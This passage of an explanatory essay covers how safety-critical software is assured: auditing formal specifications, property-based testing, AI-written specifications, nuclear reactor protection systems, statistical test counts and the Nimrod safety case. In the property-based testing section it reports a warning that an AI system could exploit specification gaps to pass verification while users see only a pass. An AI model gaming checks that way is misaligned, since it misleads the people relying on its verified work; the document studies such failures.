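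Only one of the three subclaims relies on the model checker. The template states the other two explicitly, so a reviewer can ask who the experts were and what they examined. The top claim in the example is about the model, so a case for a real device also needs a claim that the device behaves as the model does, supported by its own evidence, such as tests of the interface.

Computers can take over some of the work. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026), engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and fixed templates turn them into formulas. The system then runs the right verification tool and adds the result to the assurance case. If the software changes, it can repeat the checks automatically to keep the evidence current. Experts still have to judge whether each template captures what people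 mean by such sentences, but they can do this once per template.

### Evidence that a specification is faithful

Expert review is the usual answer to the first question. It was practical for the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement is one line built on well-studied definitions. Results for programs are much worse. CLEVER, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 161 small programming problems, each with a human-written Lean specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports an audit, done with the help of three AI systems, that found 80 of the 161 specifications arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. In 48 cases the cause was a slip in writing Lean, such as "P and Q" where the writer meant "if P then Q". In another 21, the writer had misinterpreted the problem.

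Running a specification on examples can catch many such slips. A program's specification usually has a precondition that the input must satisfy and a postcondition that the output must satisfy. Suppose the postcondition for a sorting program is that the output is in ascending order and contains every element of the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], the specification accepts the right answer, [1, 2, 3], but it also accepts [1, 2, 3, 10], because the postcondition doesn't rule out extra elements.

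Engineers can also prove consequences of the specification and check whether they are as expected. Readers could trust Lean's definition of the zeta function for this reason. An absurd consequence is just as informative. For example, Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with the counter's and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

Another method is to break the program deliberately and check that verification then fails. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet, but the average number of attempts ranged from 18 to 8,015 depending on which function they gave it. Developers therefore need to run it on the right code.

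### Testing specifications with random outputs

Property-based testing automates the search for bad examples. Yueyang Feng (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on Ilya Sergey's blog, describes three checks for an input i whose intended output is o:

- Admissibility: pre(i) is true, so the specification covers this input.
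- Soundness: post(i, o) is true, so the specification accepts the right answer.
- Uniqueness: post(i, o′) is false for every o′ other than o, so the specification rejects all wrong answers.

Testing can disprove uniqueness with a single counterexample, but it cannot prove it. For the faulty sorting specification, the testing program starts with an empty list and soon finds that the specification accepts [0] as its sorted version. Purely random outputs are seldom counterexamples, so the program also tries small changes to the right answer, such as adding 1 to a number or inserting an element.

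One of the specifications that failed was for finding the last position of a number in a sorted array, or returning −1 if the number is absent. For an empty array and the number 0, it accepted position 0 as well as −1, because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program reads beyond the end of an array, and that value matched the number being searched for. It also accepted −2. Requiring the answer to be at least −1 and less than the array's length corrects both faults. Feng warns that an AI system looking for the easiest program to verify could exploit such gaps, and the user would see only that the program had passed.

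The method flagged 13 of 188 specifications in the VERINA benchmark and 18 of the 104 CLEVER specifications that were in a suitable format. In one of the 18, the fault was in the sample program rather than the specification. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* that finding the VERINA faults this way took 9 minutes, compared with about 8 hours when an AI prover tried to prove the specifications equivalent to newly written ones.

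These faults were real, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that a specification is correct. Sosso and colleagues' audit, published after Feng and colleagues' paper, found 80 flawed specifications in CLEVER, so testing had missed most of them, even allowing for those that were never tested. The uniqueness check also makes sense only if a problem has one right answer. A program that divides a list into small and large numbers, for example, can have several right answers because each group may be in any order. In the blog post, Feng accepts these limits and adds that no method can give certainty, because whether a formal statement captures what a person meant is not a formal question.

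### When AI writes the specification or the proof

The audit of CLEVER also shows how often a valid proof rests on a bad specification. Sosso and colleagues had three AI systems write programs for the human-written specifications and prove them correct:

| AI model | Programs proved correct | Of these, proved against a flawed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 34 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 33 (31%) |
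| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 24 (31%) |

Lean accepted all of these proofs, yet almost a third established the wrong thing. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. When a specification demands too much, the proof tends to fail because no program can meet it, but a specification that demands too little can go unnoticed because it makes the proof easier.

When the AI systems wrote the specifications themselves, they did better than the human writers. With a minimal prompt and a single attempt, Claude produced a valid reading of the problem in 147 of 161 cases, GPT-5.4 in 136 and Kimi in 121. These figures depend on the AI systems' own judgement of which specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable, but CLEVER reviewed only the verdicts on its own specifications.

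CLEVER's official score gave a much lower figure for Claude, 59, because it requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to the human one. Half of the human ones were wrong, and some problems have more than one reasonable reading. The test can also be too lenient. It treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

(f satisfies P on every input) if and only if (f satisfies Q on every input)

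If P and Q are both impossible to satisfy, both sides of the equivalence are false for every program, so it holds regardless of their content. Claude proved two equivalences that were vacuous in this way.

Feng and colleagues measured the error rate of AI-written specifications for 188 VERINA problems. An AI judge had approved all the specifications, but seven were wrong or too restrictive. Property-based testing caught two of these, leaving five (just under 3%). Of VERINA's 189 human-written specifications, 16 (8.5%) were defective.

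*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports similar errors in AI-written specifications for 110 programs in Dafny, the language IronFleet is written in. The verifier accepted programs whose postconditions were wrong or too weak, and test cases then exposed the mistakes. For four programs, the researchers used tests that should fail and treated any pass as a sign of a fault in the specification. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after seeing the results. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, also conclude that a good set of tests would greatly improve the reliability of AI-written specifications.

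Many evaluations would not detect specifications that are too weak. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) notes that most automatic evaluations check only whether a postcondition is true of the correct program, and a postcondition that allows every output passes that check. It and *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore separately measure whether a specification rejects incorrect behaviour. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter post about the specification language TLA+, reports that in practice AI systems tend to write properties that are easy to state and verify very little.

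*AuXSpec* (2026) builds the tests into the training. It trains models to write executable postconditions, and accepts one only if it passes the tests and AI judges consider it faithful and not trivially true. Each output also includes a theorem stating that its postconditions are equivalent, and this theorem held for 99.2% of the accepted outputs. This is good evidence that the postconditions agree with each other, but the evidence that they match the problem still comes from the tests and the judges.

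It therefore matters who writes the tests. In Feng and colleagues' system, the same AI model writes the specification and its test cases. Three of the five remaining errors were specifications that wrongly excluded unusual cases, and the tests missed these errors because they did not include those cases. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues recommended that people who had not written a specification write its tests. The same precaution applies when an AI model writes the specification, because a second model or a person is less likely to overlook the same cases.

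## The Sizewell B reactor: combining tests with analysis

Britain's nuclear regulator insisted on independent checks of this kind for Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk whose designers wanted computers to shut it down in an emergency. It asked for evidence that the developers had worked well and evidence from people who had not written the software. The plant has generated electricity since February 1995, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025) has reviewed its safety for the decade to 2035.

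### The protection system and the two legs of its case

The primary protection system monitors the neutron flux in the core, the positions of the control rods and other quantities. It must trip the reactor when conditions reach a safety limit, and it must start the emergency equipment that limits the consequences of a failure (Ward, 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*). A trip sends the control rods into the core from above and stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the reactor still needs cooling. TU Dortmund's *Fallstudien* (2024) puts this heat at about 5% of full power, or 174 megawatts at Sizewell B.

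The computers work in four separate channels, which Wilson calls guardlines in *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*. The system acts when two of the four signal that action is needed, so one broken sensor or circuit board can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. Voting gives little protection against a software fault, because every channel that runs the software has the same fault. In research for the regulator, the ATLAS Consortium reports that safety analysts conservatively assume that a software failure disables all such channels at once.

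The designers therefore added a secondary protection system that used no computers. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the primary system was to protect against all faults and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults". This meant that only the computer-based primary system would protect the reactor against the rarest faults.

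In October 1991, another minister told Parliament that the regulator would not let the software operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard, the regulator wanted a demonstration of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from the prototype to the finished product.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe the result as a two-legged argument, meaning two separate lines of reasoning for the same claim. One leg argues from how the developers worked, and the other from direct examination of what they built. A fault reaches the reactor only if the developers make it and the examiners miss it. British regulators now call the two legs production excellence and independent confidence building. They normally credit a complex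 computer system with no better than about one failure in ten demands unless its owner supplies both. Even then, they regard one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) as the best figure that anyone can justify with current techniques. To argue for a figure better than one in ten, owners use ESS.27, the one key principle in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* written specifically for such systems.

Nuclear Electric at first claimed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ for the computer-based system, or no more than one failure in every 10,000 times it was called on. The regulator accepted a case based on 10⁻³. This weaker figure was easier to accept because the secondary system backed up the computers against the more frequent faults.

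### What each check examined

For the static analysis, analysts used the MALPAS tools to examine about 100,000 lines of code without running them. The tools work out what a piece of code does to its inputs and compare this with a mathematical statement of what it should do. The specification was in English, so the analysts first had to translate it into mathematics. The analysis was also retrospective, as Ward's title indicates, so they had to take the code as they found it, whereas the seL4 developers designed their kernel with a proof in mind.

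A second check, described in EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011), looked for compiler bugs. Engineers translated both the source code and the machine code from the computers' memory into MALPAS's language. They used one tool to describe what each small fragment did and another to prove that its source and machine-code versions were equivalent. The check covered the whole primary protection system except some less critical self-testing modules. The seL4 developers checked GCC's output in much the same way about twenty years later.

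The third check was to run the system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme of tests on representative equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The harness fed the system simulated readings from reactor emergencies, and an oracle checked whether it had responded correctly. Engineers had to alter some of the system's built-in time delays so that each test would finish in a reasonable time. The tested system therefore differed slightly from the installed one, and the case needed a sideclaim that the difference did not matter.

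These checks compensated for one another's weaknesses. The static analysis could cover inputs that no tester would think of, but it did not cover the electronics. The tests exercised the electronics and software together but sampled only some emergencies. Neither could reliably find a mistake in the English specification. The tests might reveal one if the oracle's answers were based on what the reactor needed, but an oracle that followed the specification would repeat its mistakes.

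### How many tests a claim needs

The reasoning behind the 3/n bound for driverless cars applies to demands as well as miles. The 3/n bound is for 95% confidence, and for 99% it rises to about 4.6/n. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, supporting a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes 4,603 failure-free tests. For 10⁻⁴, the same calculation gives 46,050.

The tests must also resemble the demands that the reactor will really make, in the right proportions. Bloomfield and Littlewood show how doubt about this limits the value of testing. Suppose engineers have run the 4,603 tests but are only 99% sure that the tests are representative. If they assume the worst when the tests are unrepresentative, their doubt about the claim nearly doubles, from 1% to

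0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199

Running more tests reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so their doubt can never fall below 1%.

If a system fails one test, engineers can still support a failure probability of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, provided the system passes 6,635 other tests. But Littlewood and Wright (2007) point out in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that the British nuclear industry would not accept a system that had failed a test, whatever the statistics allowed.

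Testing a protection system is feasible because each demand is short and a simulator can produce one at any time. If a test took, say, ten minutes, 4,603 tests would take about a month and 46,050 most of a year. An airliner's flight control software has to work continuously, so each hour of evidence takes an hour to collect. Supporting the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 99% confidence would take 4.6 times the 115,000 years mentioned at the start. Even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than five centuries.

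Modest claims need much less testing. Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, report 395 failure-free tests of a replacement computer system for the Dungeness B power station, which gave at least 98% confidence in the claim made for it. By the same reasoning, that many tests would support a figure of about 10⁻². Walker (2024), in *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing*, reports that another programme cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic. Its designers divided the plant's operation into four sequences, such as start-up and normal running, and gave equal weight to four kinds of electrical fault within each sequence. The assumption that the tests are representative depends on such weights, so a reviewer should ask where they came from.

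### The same approach at Hinkley Point C

The arithmetic also explains a disagreement over Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant now under construction in Somerset. In 2011, its designers, EDF and AREVA, proposed 5,000 statistical tests of the main protection system, but ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the regulator expected 50,000. With 99% confidence, 5,000 tests without a failure support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, while 50,000 support one ten times lower, 10⁻⁴.

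EDF and AREVA agreed to study how long the larger number of tests would take. They planned to test one of the system's four divisions on real hardware and simulate the other three, and to research whether a simulator could eventually replace the real hardware. They also expected to argue that later versions of the software would need fewer tests. As with Waymo's releases, that argument needs a sideclaim that the changes have not made the system less safe. The regulator wanted the independent checks done on the final version of the software, so that the evidence would apply to what the plant uses.

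The other checks from Sizewell B also continue. In 2011, EDF and AREVA were studying whether they could compare source code with machine code again, and considered a suite of compiler tests as an alternative. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to assess the protection software with MALPAS, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020). Atkins expected this to be the largest proof yet completed with the tools. The assessment has to come before any fuel goes into the reactors. The design again includes a backup without computers, which EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* calls the Non-Computerised Safety System.

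When ONR (2024) inspected the work in Erlangen, Germany, in March 2024, engineers were running functional tests on the first version of the protection system. The second version would in effect be the one delivered to the site. The inspectors described the system as large and complex, and said testing was a significant part of its safety justification.

### Adding confidence that there are no faults

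The number of tests falls sharply if engineers also have reason to think that the system has no faults at all. Rushby derives the effect from the rule that the probability of an event is the sum of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(fails) = P(fails | no faults) × P(no faults) + P(fails | faulty) × P(faulty)

By Rushby's definition, a system without faults cannot fail, so the first product is zero. This leaves

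P(fails) = P(fails | faulty) × P(faulty)

Suppose the analysis and the quality of the development give 90% confidence that the system has no faults, and tests show that even a faulty version would fail no more than once in 100 demands. The probability of failure on a demand is then at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻³. Supporting the 10⁻² figure at 99% confidence takes 459 tests, about a tenth of the number needed to support 10⁻³ by testing alone.

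This 10⁻³ is an average over a 90% chance that the system never fails and a 10% chance that it fails as often as once in 100 demands. The average is the right figure for working out expected harm. But an engineer could be only 90% confident that the system's true failure probability is below 10⁻³, whereas 4,603 tests give 99% confidence. Rushby also warns that the short derivation is incomplete, because a full treatment must justify assessing the two factors separately.

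The formula does not rescue a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If regulators assume that a faulty airliner system will certainly fail, they need 99.9999999% confidence that it has no faults, which Rushby calls completely implausible. Rushby therefore goes back to the underlying requirement, that no catastrophic failure should occur in the life of an aircraft type. Let p stand for the confidence that the system has no faults, and q for the chance that a faulty one fails on any single flight. The chance of completing n flights without a failure is

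p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

This probability never falls below p, however large n becomes. A 90% chance of no such failure in a whole fleet's lifetime is respectable, but a regulator who approves ten aircraft types on this basis should expect one of them to be faulty. The regulator therefore also needs evidence that a faulty system would fail only rarely, and a record of flights without failure can provide it.

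### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An assessor applying it here would need a prior belief about every possible value of q, which Rushby thinks would be hard to justify to a regulator. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only p and assumes the worst about q. Strigini and Povyakalo, whose result Rushby uses, proved that the worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a single value of q.

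Suppose a system has survived r demands and we want to know the chance that it will survive r more. For a given q, the chance is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)²ʳ] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

A large q does little harm to this figure, because a system that failed so often would probably have failed already. A very small q does little harm either, because such a system will probably survive the next r demands too. The worst value lies in between, at about 0.72/r when p is 90%. Minimising the expression for three values of p gives these results:

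| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Lowest chance of surviving as long again |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% |

Based on the record alone, the chance was only about even. A failure-free record is therefore much more informative about the future when there are also good reasons to believe that the system has no faults.

Rushby uses this to explain how regulators can reasonably approve an airliner. All the airplanes of one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but there are perhaps a thousand test flights before approval, far too few to support a prediction for the type's whole lifetime. At first, however, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the airplanes are in service. The record from those months supports a prediction for the next period, when the fleet is larger, and so on. If a fault appears, investigators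 report it and the regulator orders a correction, which improves safety.

All these results depend on p, which nobody can measure. Rushby suggests treating the system as a random choice from all those that the same methods would produce for the same requirements, with p as the share that have no faults. By the 3/n bound, showing that p is at least 90% would take about 30 comparable systems, all known to be free of faults. Engineers cannot establish this by observation, because a system that has not failed may still have faults. The cache fault in seL4, for example, went unnoticed for years despite the kernel's proofs.

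Rushby also counts wrong requirements and false assumptions as faults, so an assessor who bases 90% confidence on proofs and code reviews alone has left out part of what the figure has to cover. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that specialists agree nobody can credibly claim to be certain that even a fairly simple system is perfect. A claim of 90% confidence is much weaker, so a careful assessor might defend it for a small, well-studied protection system. Multiplying the benefit of the tests by 100 instead of 10 would require 99% confidence, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify 99% rather than 90%.

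### When the two legs share a doubt

*Reliability Limits of Programmable Protection Systems*, a University of Bristol research project for the British government, says that statistical testing and formal methods are the only scientifically defensible ways to show how reliable protection software is, and that combining them is promising. How much the combination adds depends on whether the two kinds of evidence are likely to be wrong at the same time.

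Bloomfield and Littlewood give a simple example with invented figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind the tests are false, and a 10% chance that the system is unsafe even if they are true. Testing alone then gives at least 81% confidence. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the proof uses a wrong specification, so that the proof alone gives 90%. For the combined case to be misleading, the specification must be wrong and the tests must also mislead. If these two doubts are independent, the chance is

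0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.019

and confidence rises to 98.1%. If the assumptions behind the tests are false exactly when the specification is wrong, confidence stays at 90%, and the tests have added nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood think some connection is likely, because engineers who misunderstood the reactor when they designed the tests have probably misunderstood it elsewhere. They also cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, in which physicists all over the world, checking one another's work, still overestimated their accuracy.

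Littlewood and Wright examine such connections in a more detailed model, using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities influence others. The specification may be right or wrong, and this affects both the quality of the system and the test oracle. They pessimistically assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds and that a wrong oracle passes every test. The claim is that the system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000.

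In one example, either a successful proof or successful testing alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give only 1.4%. Recalculating the example from its inputs shows that almost nine-tenths of the remaining 4.5% comes from the case in which the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Neither more tests nor a better proof tool would reduce that part.

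Another example has a stranger result:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Either piece of evidence raises confidence on its own, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it, because a successful proof makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. The imaginary expert is almost certain that the specification is correct, but thinks that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification are perfect. A proof against a correct specification should therefore nearly always fail, while a proof against a wrong one is bound to succeed. When the proof succeeds after the tests, the probability that the specification is wrong rises from about 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so doubt about the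 oracle rises by about the same amount, and a wrong oracle would make the 10,006 passes worthless as evidence.

Too many passes can arouse suspicion in the same way. In a third example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the expert's probability that the oracle is wrong and missing failures rises from under 1% to 47%.

Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this would happen with real experts and real systems, and they admit that some of their inputs look unlikely. Their pessimistic assumptions also contribute to the reversal, although they think it could survive milder ones. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence. The reasoning behind the reversal is still sensible, since an engineer who sees a complicated program pass a proof more easily than expected ought to reread the specification. A safety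 case that combines the two kinds of evidence therefore needs separate evidence about the specification and the oracle.

### How wrong specifications get through testing

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a report mainly about carrying confidence up through a whole argument, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use a small network to show what happens when a specification and an oracle go wrong together. They say they "plucked from the air" the input figures, so only the relationships between the results matter. A system counts as correct here if it meets the informal requirements, regardless of its specification.

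| | Specification right | Specification wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 99% | 1% |
| Chance that the system is correct | 99% | 50% |
| Chance that the oracle is right | 95% | 2% |

The chance of passing the tests depends on the system and the oracle:

| | Oracle right | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

It is easiest to follow the calculation for 10,000 systems:

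1. Of the 9,900 systems with a right specification, 1% are incorrect, which makes 99. Each has a 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25% chance of passing, so about 6 pass.
2. Of the 100 systems with a wrong specification, half are incorrect, which makes 50. Each has a 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 30% = 29.5% chance of passing, so about 15 pass.
3. Altogether, about 21 of the 149 incorrect systems pass, or 14%.
4. The other 9,851 systems are correct. Those with a right specification pass 97.5% of the time and those with a wrong one 51% of the time, so about 9,582 pass, or 97%.

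Wrong specifications account for 50 of the 149 incorrect systems (34%) before testing, and for 70% of the incorrect systems that pass. The tests remove most systems that depart from a correct specification, but many systems with a wrong specification pass because the oracle usually contains the same mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby print different results, with 33% of incorrect systems and 98.5% of correct ones passing. These results don't follow from their printed tables, but they do if an incorrect system passes a wrong oracle 86% of the time instead of 30%, and the calculation includes the assessment of testability described next. Changing one invented entry therefore more than doubles the share of incorrect systems that pass.

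Rushby's model of testing under DO-178C included the same assessment. In that model, 95% of correct specifications get a high rating for testability, but only 20% of incorrect ones do. If developers test only systems whose specifications have a high rating, the printed tables give a pass rate of about 8% for incorrect systems, instead of 14%. Much of the gain comes from rejecting incorrect specifications before testing starts.

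Developers could also have the oracle written by people who work from the reactor's needs and have not seen the software specification. If such an oracle were right 95% of the time, whether or not the specification was right, about 6% of incorrect systems would pass. Wrong specifications would account for 34% of those, the same share as before testing.

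## The Nimrod safety case and Assurance 2.0: recording doubts in the argument

Independent checkers can find a developer's mistakes only if they examine the work. The independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol airplane, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The airplane exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. It was the deadliest single incident for British service personnel since the Falklands War, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official inquiry.

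Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling. It left through a relief valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a hot-air pipe. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* points out that the valve and the pipe were both working as designed. As in the Tempe crash, checking each part against its design would have found nothing wrong.

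### Open hazards and false statements

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

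BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot-air pipe, was both. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader afterwards said the explosion should have been graded higher than "improbable".

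Several statements that made the fire seem unlikely or controllable were false. The Military Aviation Authority lists them:

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the airplane |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air pipe is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it throughout flight, for extra air conditioning |
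| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks in 1988 |

These are false assumptions about the world, and finding them required no advanced analysis. An engineer could have looked in the bay for the fire equipment, and any crew could have explained when the pipe was in use. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the case, and few people there knew it existed.

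The leak rate was also implausible. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 airplanes flying nonstop for a year. If the rate was meant for each coupling separately, and an airplane had a hundred couplings, 30 leaks would still take about 34 airplanes flying nonstop for a year.

### Thirty years of flying as evidence

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even a record without failures is weak evidence by itself, and the Nimrod's record included failures. One crew had ditched a Nimrod after a fire that they could not put out. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The early years were also evidence about a differently equipped aircraft, because the manufacturers had extended the hot-air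 system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Since the late 1990s, the RAF had flown the ageing fleet much harder.

The assumption also made the safety case nearly worthless as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, that compares confidence in a claim C after seeing the evidence E with confidence beforehand:

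log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

If reviewers are 99% sure that an airplane is safe both before and after they read the safety case, the logarithm is zero because the case has added nothing to their confidence. Evidence that moves an assessor from 50% to 90% scores about 0.26 with logarithms to base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that safety cases invite this kind of confirmation bias because their authors set out to argue that a system is safe. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm, as they do in a hazard analysis.

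Haddon-Cave made much the same criticism, calling military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He warned that diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation can make this worse, because they start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha inquiry had done much to spread safety cases, later heard similar complaints at an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses described safety cases written by outside consultants to satisfy the regulations, and auditors who followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

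Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving maintainers and crews a major part in writing them. Involving maintainers and crews would probably have exposed the errors about the hot-air pipe and the leaks. Renaming the cases would help less, because a project team that believes its airplane is safe can still write a complacent risk case.

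The Nimrod is strong evidence that a safety case can hide a danger. It is weaker evidence that the format is to blame, because people who treated the work as a tick-box exercise might have been equally careless with a list of prescribed tests. Still, it is fair to expect any reply to Leveson's objection to make the search for faults a required part of the case.

### How Assurance 2.0 builds an argument

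Assurance 2.0, the method of Bloomfield and Rushby, tries to meet that condition by restricting how authors build the argument and recording every doubt about it. It allows five kinds of argument block, shown here with invented examples for the Nimrod:

| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "The bay is safe" becomes "fires in the bay are rarer than an agreed limit" |
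| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | A claim about the fleet becomes a claim about the airplane that engineers inspected |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | One subclaim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Derives a value from other values | The rate of fires follows from the rate of leaks and the chance that a leak ignites |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a piece of evidence | "Inspectors found no gaps in the insulation" rests on their report |

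Each block can have a sideclaim. For the substitution in the table, the sideclaim is that the rest of the fleet is in the same condition as the inspected airplane. Writing this down encourages someone to check the other airplanes.

Every reasoning step must also be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, the claim above them must be true. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby say, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a danger. They accept that the top claim can be no more than reasonable or plausible, because the same is true of the evidence and the justifications.

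Reviewers then assess whether the argument is valid and sound. It is valid if its parts connect properly and every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption, which a computer can check. It is sound if it is valid and its evidence and reasoning steps deserve belief. Judging soundness takes a person, because the software that supports the method does not interpret the claims and would accept a false one such as "the bay has fire suppression".

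### Defeaters, residual doubts and when to stop

Anyone who suspects a fault adds a doubt to the diagram, pointing at the suspect claim or step. It may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Whoever investigates it sharpens it into a defeater, a specific reason why the claim or step might be wrong, and gives the defeater a small argument of its own. There are three main outcomes:

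- The investigation confirms the defeater. The developers must then change the argument, and perhaps the system.
- The investigation refutes it, often by means of a second defeater aimed at the first. Both stay in the record for later reviewers who have the same worry.
- The developers accept it as a residual doubt, and justify treating its consequences as insignificant.

While a defeater is confirmed or still under investigation, the software marks the affected claim and the higher claims that depend on it as unsupported. It does not usually mark them as false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

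Authors can also reverse the whole argument by starting with the claim that the system is unsafe and trying to refute every reason for believing it. This approach, called eliminative argumentation, is the closest to what Leveson recommends. A team has applied it to the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, which depends on how likely the developers are to have misjudged the doubt and on the worst that could then happen:

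- A significant doubt is above the threshold of concern by itself. It cannot remain as a residual doubt, so the developers must remove or reduce it.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. Ten warnings from a static analyser that people have had to judge by eye might be acceptable, and a hundred might not.
- Minor doubts are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
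- Negligible doubts stay below it even when there are many, as with warnings about programming style.

The work stops when the argument is indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. Here it means that the developers have considered credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident none is left that would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, provided they are known and would not change the decision.

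Under these rules, H73 would have been an unsupported claim, and the software would have shown "the Nimrod is safe" as unsupported too. BAE Systems would have found it much harder to give the impression at a meeting that the work was complete. But the project team could still have accepted H73 as a negligible doubt, much as it classed the hazard as "tolerable". The stopping rule has the same weakness, because people who already believe that an airplane is safe will find few objections credible. Someone who doesn't share that belief has to raise them.

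### Two defeaters for a formally verified program

Bloomfield and Rushby keep complicated logic outside the argument. They use a proof about a program as evidence for a simple claim, such as "source code x satisfies specification y". The evidence is "formally verified by z", with an account of the proof and reasons to trust the tools. They call this pattern an assurance theory, and developers can reuse it for other programs.

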